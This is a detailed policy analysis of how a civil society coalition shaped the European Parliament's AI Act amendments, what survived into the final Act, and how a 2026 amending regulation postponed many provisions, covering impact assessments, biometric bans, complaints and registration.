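| Reducing the harm | Clear steps, and how well they are likely to work | A detailed plan |
| Oversight, complaints and redress | No | Yes |
| Consultation | Six weeks | Six weeks, but optional for small and medium-sized companies |
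| When to repeat it | Each new deployment | First use, or when circumstances change |
| Publication | Results, by every deployer | Summary, by public authorities and the largest platforms |

The sentence on consultation in both texts contains the same run of 26 words, including the list "equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies". Both texts then require the deployer to "allow a period of six weeks for bodies to respond". Two people designing such an assessment independently might both include its purpose and the groups affected, but they would be unlikely to write the same sentence about consultation.

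A mistaken cross-reference supports the same conclusion. Both texts tie publication to a duty to register under "Article 51(2)". Parliament's Article 51 has no paragraph 2 and puts the deployer's duty to register in paragraph 1a. The coalition had evidently planned a second paragraph, though its draft has only placeholder text for Article 51. The simplest explanation is that somebody adapted the coalition's article and forgot to correct the number.

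EDRi's published paper on deployers' duties contains neither the six-week period nor the list of bodies, so whoever brought them into Parliament probably had the fuller draft or an amendment based on it. The article could also come from an earlier text by another organisation, such as ECNL, but ECNL belonged to the coalition.

This is strong evidence that the coalition supplied much of the wording. It doesn't show that Parliament would have left out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) without the coalition, because several political groups wanted one and their staff could have written it. It also doesn't show which MEP introduced the text or why others accepted it.

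Parliament's changes mostly made the assessment less demanding and less public. Deployers could reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, and those using AI to run critical infrastructure would not need one. Only some deployers would have to publish, a limit that EDRi's *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023) called "an arbitrary distinction". But Parliament strengthened the article in one respect. A deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have to inform the provider and the national authority, as well as refrain from using the system. The authority would have to take this into account in its investigations, whereas the coalition had written only that it "may" do so.

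### Registration, explanation and complaints

Parliament would require public authorities and "gatekeepers" to register their use of high-risk systems. Gatekeepers are the very large platforms designated under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Other deployers could register voluntarily (amendments 479 and 480), so a bank that used AI to score borrowers, or an ordinary employer that used it to rank applicants, could stay out of the database. The coalition had wanted both to register, and public authorities to register their low-risk systems too.

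Under amendment 630, people could ask for an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected them. The deployer would explain the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the data used. The right covered decisions in which a human took part, as the coalition had asked. The explanation did not have to include a comparison with people in similar circumstances. Social Europe reports that the plenary rejected extending the right to all AI systems.

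Parliament's position allowed individuals to complain to a national authority and go to court if it ignored them (amendments 628 and 629). The coalition's draft contains nearly the same rule, with the same three-month limit, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence. Parliament's version calls the person complaining the "data subject", a GDPR term that the coalition had replaced with "person", so Parliament's drafters probably worked from the GDPR itself. The rapporteurs had themselves proposed a right to complain in April 2022.

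Parliament did not adopt the coalition's proposed right to claim compensation from the deployer. According to Social Europe, it also voted against letting public interest organisations complain without a request from an affected person. Instead, amendment 631 would add the AI Act to the laws that approved bodies can enforce through collective actions on behalf of consumers. This would help someone treated unfairly by an online lender, but would be of little use to an asylum seeker or a criminal suspect, who is not acting as a consumer.

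### The high-risk filter

Under the Commission's proposal, any system for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. Parliament added the condition that the system must also pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights (amendment 234). Providers would judge this themselves. The FRIA, registration and the right to an explanation applied only to high-risk systems, so a provider could remove all three by judging that its system posed no significant risk.

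According to Computer Weekly, the Council had already included a filter that exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Leufer could not think of a product that served a purpose listed in Annex III and was merely accessory, and he feared that providers would claim the exemption to avoid the rules. He called Parliament's version "something much worse". In *European Parliament*, EDRi's appeal to MEPs before the vote, the coalition had asked for a classification process with "no loophole".

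Some filter is defensible, because a use such as recruitment can include software that does little more than put application forms in order. Parliament also attached a check that critics tend to overlook. A provider that considered its system harmless would have to send its reasons to the national authority, which would have three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and started selling it before the three months were up could be fined (amendments 235 and 236). But the authority would need to reply only if it disagreed, so an understaffed one could let a weak claim through by not replying.

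### The remaining six papers

- **Updating the risk categories: in part.** The Commission could add whole new areas to the high-risk list, but could not extend the list of bans by itself. A new AI Office would develop a method for reviewing all the lists.
- **Accessibility: not for all systems.** Outside the high-risk category, it remained a matter for voluntary codes of conduct.
- **Environmental transparency: in part.** Providers of high-risk systems would document energy use, without having to publish it. Developers of foundation models, the large models behind systems like ChatGPT, would register the computing power and time they used for training.
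- **High-risk uses of biometrics: at least in part.** Parliament added most permitted biometric identification, and the inference of personal characteristics from biometrics, to the high-risk list.
- **National security: a dispute with the Council.** Computer Weekly reported in May 2023 that EDRi and Access Now still wanted the exemption removed.
- **Technical standards: in part.** Parliament called for balanced representation in standard-setting, but wanted standards to cover "all requirements" of the Act, whereas the coalition wanted to keep decisions about fundamental rights out of them.

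### Other sources of the same demands

In its statement on the committee vote, EDRi wrote that MEPs had heeded more than 80 civil society groups and tens of thousands of Reclaim Your Face supporters. The timing of the bans on RBI, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation is consistent with this claim, since all three were missing from the April draft. MEPs also widened the predictive policing ban in the direction the coalition had asked for in its reply.

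The coalition was not alone in wanting the RBI ban. The EU's data protection authorities had called for one in June 2021, and that October Parliament had opposed predictive policing and facial recognition in public spaces in a resolution on AI in criminal law. Neither position depended on the 2022 papers, although EDRi and its allies had also lobbied MEPs over the resolution. Parliament's amendment 2 added a reference to the data protection authorities' opinion on the AI Act. This is only weak evidence of the authorities' influence, because EU laws routinely cite such opinions, and amendment 1 adds a similar reference to the European Central Bank's opinion.

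The demand for a FRIA had other supporters. In its reply, published by Fair Trials, the coalition notes that members of the Dutch parliament had voted for mandatory human rights assessments of AI systems. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, links Parliament's position to another source, the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of citizens' debates that had called for human oversight of AI.

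Industry groups opposed the longer lists of banned and high-risk uses that the coalition supported. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told Computer Weekly that the lists would burden or even prohibit useful applications. Parliament adopted them despite this opposition, but that does not show how much of the result was due to the coalition rather than to MEPs who already agreed with it.

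Academic research offers limited help in judging whether MEPs would have voted differently without civil society groups. Fenner, in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, notes that little empirical work has examined civil society's role in shaping the Act. From policy and campaign documents, she finds that established digital rights groups emphasised fundamental rights while newer AI-focused groups emphasised existential risk, a split she attributes to differences in the groups' institutions, organisation and funding. She studies how the groups tried to influence the Act and why they chose their issues, but not their effect on MEPs' votes.

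## What survived in the final Act and its 2026 amendment

In the trilogue, Parliament had to reconcile its text with that of the Council, whose member governments wanted more freedom for their police and border authorities. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and reached an informal agreement with Parliament on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The final Act, which both institutions endorsed in spring 2024, contains weaker versions of most of what the coalition had gained in June 2023. In 2026 the EU postponed many of these provisions before they had applied.

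### The trilogue

The Council wanted to exclude AI used for national security from the Act. It also wanted to keep police and migration authorities' systems out of the public database, relax the human oversight rules for those systems, and leave border areas out of the definition of publicly accessible spaces, where live RBI would be banned. All four aims appear in the annex to Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, a coalition statement of September 2023 that asks negotiators to reject them. The annex is an opponent's list and doesn't give the governments' reasons, but all four exemptions it lists are in the final Act in some form.

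The coalition had first set out its demands in July, in a statement on Amnesty International's website with about 150 signatories. Several of these demands, such as the bans on profiling migrants and the duty on every deployer to register, had already failed in Parliament, so its negotiators had no mandate to insist on them. The coalition also asked negotiators to remove the high-risk filter, although Parliament's and the Council's texts both contained one by then. The September statement was more practical. It concentrated on policing, borders and national security, and in several places asked negotiators to keep a particular article of Parliament's text.

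Companies had far more access to politicians than the coalition did. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examines the 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered between 1 January and 12 October 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them, or about two-thirds, and civil society for one in ten. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry and twelve with civil society.

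The figure for MEPs is weaker evidence about the trilogue than it seems, because 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament voted in June. The group also counted any meeting whose description mentioned AI, whether or not it concerned the Act, and it had signed both of the coalition's 2023 statements. Still, none of this is likely to explain such a large gap.

*Byte by byte* also describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to governments, with the company's own wording in a column beside the three institutions' texts. The coalition had similarly offered MEPs ready-made wording in 2022, but with a much smaller staff. Most of the corporate lobbying concerned foundation models, which the 2022 papers largely did not cover. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that France, Germany and Italy were blocking rules on these models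 late in the talks. Corporate lobbying is therefore a poor explanation for the police exemptions, which governments wanted for their own authorities, but a better one for the high-risk filter, which directly benefits providers.

### Facial recognition

The final Act dropped most of Parliament's ban on live remote biometric identification. Article 5(1)(h) binds only law enforcement, so a supermarket may still run facial recognition on its customers if it complies with the high-risk rules and data protection law. The Act restores the Commission's three exceptions for the police, but officers may look for suspects only in sixteen kinds of offence, and only where the maximum sentence is at least four years. This list is shorter than the Commission's and omits, for example, forging administrative documents. Police must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment first, which the Commission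 had not proposed.

In April 2024, the coalition warned in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) that the Act "paves the way" to legalising live facial recognition in public. Whether that happens depends on national parliaments, because police can use the exceptions to the ban only in countries that have passed a law allowing them to. The ban also covers less space than the coalition wanted. The Act's definition of a publicly accessible space, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes only physical places, and Recital 19 also excludes border control.

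The rules on recorded footage moved further from Parliament's position. Parliament would have allowed police to search recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation. Article 26(10) lets them search for a suspect in any offence, with authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, which they may request up to 48 hours late. They need no authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as footage of an assault.

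According to the coalition, several lawmakers defended this compromise by pointing to the safeguards they had won. Article 26(10) contains some that the Commission had not proposed. Police may not search footage in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not make a decision that harms someone solely because the software found a match.

The coalition replied that police could easily get around the safeguards and that the threshold, suspicion of any crime, is lower than under existing data protection law. Article 26(10) does set a lower threshold, but Article 2(7) leaves data protection law in force, so police still have to meet the stricter test.

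### The other bans

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Parliament's version did not contain the word "solely", and it also covered groups and administrative offences. A provider can now argue that its software is legal because it also uses some verifiable fact about the person's conduct. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, since it concerns only the risk that an individual will offend.

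The final ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Parliament had also wanted to ban its use by police and border authorities, but they may use it under the high-risk rules. An interview system like iBorderCtrl would therefore be legal, although asylum seekers were among the people the coalition most wanted to protect from emotion recognition. The ban on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases survived almost unchanged.

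The coalition's assessment misdescribes the law on biometric categorisation. It groups the practice with emotion recognition and says that both are "prohibited in the workplace and in education settings" but still allowed for police and migration authorities. Article 5 bans them separately, and only the ban on emotion recognition is limited to work and education. The ban on categorisation applies everywhere and covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

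The coalition had some reason to worry about the police. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether the quoted words exempt all police categorisation or only the sorting of datasets. They don't mention migration authorities. The list of traits also leaves out disability and gender, which the coalition had asked to include.

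### Migration, policing and national security

The final Act contains none of the migration-specific bans that the coalition proposed. Negotiators kept Parliament's entry on the high-risk list for systems that detect or identify people at borders, but removed the one for systems that forecast migration. The coalition complained that the list leaves out fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification at close range. The general entry on biometrics does leave these out, but the migration entry covers "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", with an exception only for checking travel documents, so it may include a scanner that border guards use to identify people.

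Police and migration authorities will register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read (Article 49(4)), so journalists and affected people will not be able to look up which systems they use. Article 14(5), in the text published by the Council of the EU, normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

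The coalition did better on the EU's migration databases. Under Article 111, AI systems already in use there no longer have an open-ended exemption. They must comply by the end of 2030, and the Article 5 bans already apply to them. The coalition objected that this gives the authorities years to make such surveillance normal. That is a fair complaint about the timing, but an exemption with an end date is closer to the coalition's original request than an open-ended one.

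The Council got the national security exclusion it wanted. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, a system that police also use for ordinary investigations would still fall under the Act.

### The impact assessment

In its assessment, the coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need" for FRIAs. This is its best-supported claim of influence because Parliament had adopted much of its wording, though little of that wording remains in Article 27.

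Parliament would have required a fundamental rights impact assessment from nearly every deployer of a high-risk system. Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these services. A private company that uses software to rank job applicants doesn't have to carry out an assessment, although recruitment is a high-risk use.

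The assessment is also shorter. Deployers describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. They also state what they will do if the risks materialise. The final text omits environmental effects and the rule that a deployer must not use the system if it has no adequate way to reduce the risks. The coalition's main criticism is that nobody has to decide whether the risks are acceptable or try to prevent them. This is an accurate reading of Article 27, though a deployer that discriminates would still break other laws.

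Late in the talks, according to the coalition, negotiators removed the duty to consult outsiders. They also removed the six-week period for replies and the sentence that Parliament had taken almost word for word from the coalition's draft. Recital 96, which is not binding, now suggests only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups and civil society organisations.

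Deployers have to send their results to the market surveillance authority, but the authority doesn't have to approve them. Public authorities other than police and migration authorities will publish a summary in the EU database, while a bank will publish nothing. The coalition's design relied mainly on outside scrutiny to check careless assessments, so its loss probably matters more than the shorter list of contents.

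### Registration, complaints and explanations

The coalition also claimed credit for persuading lawmakers to extend transparency duties to deployers. The evidence for this is weaker, because the rapporteurs had proposed registration by public authorities in April 2022, before the package appeared. The final Act keeps that duty and drops Parliament's extension to the largest platforms. Under Article 26(11), deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, which is close to the proposal in Panoptykon's paper.

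Article 85 appears to let public interest organisations complain to national authorities, although the coalition objected that they still could not. It gives the right to "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act, and an association is a legal person. On this point the final Act appears to go further than Parliament, whose plenary had voted against allowing such organisations to complain.

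In other respects the right is weaker. An authority has to take complaints into account in its market surveillance, but it has no three-month deadline, and the Act omits Parliament's proposed right to go to court if the authority ignores a complaint. The Act also doesn't include a right to compensation.

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system from Annex III and they believe the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Parliament would also have required the deployer to disclose the data used. The right does not apply where another EU law already provides one. The final Act kept collective actions in the form Parliament proposed, which covers only consumers.

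### The high-risk filter and the smaller papers

Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasons and register the system, but the three-month review that Parliament had attached is gone. The coalition called the result "a self-regulatory exercise". Its assessment doesn't mention that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Most software that ranks applicants or scores claimants profiles them, so the exemption is narrower than the coalition implied.

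Providers who use the filter must register systems they supply to police and migration authorities, but in the non-public section and without giving their reasons. The coalition also wrote, incorrectly, that these providers don't have to register such systems.

The remaining papers had mixed results:

- **Accessibility:** Article 16(l) applies the EU's accessibility laws to high-risk systems only.
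- **Environment:** providers of general-purpose models have to document energy use for the authorities, but not publish it.
- **Updating the lists:** the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the existing areas, as in its 2021 proposal.
- **High-risk uses of biometrics:** the list includes remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive traits where these are legal.
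- **Standards:** Article 40 calls for balanced representation of interests, but standards may still cover all the high-risk requirements.

### The 2026 amendment

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The coalition had wanted the Act to rely less on standards, and the wait for them has postponed several of the rights and duties it campaigned for.

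The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves the requirements for Annex III systems and the duties of their providers and deployers to 2 December 2027. It leaves the chapters on registration and remedies at the original date.

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on scraping, predictive policing, emotion recognition and categorisation; limits on live RBI | 2 February 2025 |
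| Energy documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Collective actions for consumers | 27 July 2026 |
| Complaints (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanations (Article 86) and registration (Article 49) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| FRIA, notices to affected people, accessibility, limits on post RBI | 2 December 2027 |
| Existing systems in the EU's migration databases | By 31 December 2030 |

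People can therefore complain about a prohibited practice today, but not about a missing fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It is less clear whether they can demand an explanation, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody has to explain or register one until then.

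The safeguards on recorded footage that lawmakers had cited to defend their compromise are also on hold. Only a small part of the coalition's proposals on notification applies. The transparency duties in Article 50 kept their date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These duties include telling people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them, with exceptions for some police uses.

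A provider that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers or banks have no such deadline. The original Act had a similar exemption, so the amendment mainly gives providers sixteen more months to qualify for it.

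The Commission had also proposed to abolish registration for providers who use the high-risk filter. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, but providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The public will still see which exemption a provider relies on, and national authorities can request the full assessment.

The change to the FRIA is less serious. A deployer can now cite or copy the parts of its data protection impact assessment that overlap with the FRIA. The coalition's own draft had allowed organisations to carry out the two assessments together.

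The amendment adds bans on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers break the law if they design a system to produce such material, or if their system can easily produce it and they have not taken reasonable precautions. Neither ban comes from the 2022 package, which did not deal with generated sexual imagery.

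Civil society groups objected to the Commission's wider "digital omnibus", which included the AI amendment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* describes "massive pushback" in a passage mainly about proposed cuts to data protection. Those cuts would also matter for AI because the AI Act relies on data protection law to limit the police uses of facial recognition that it does not ban.
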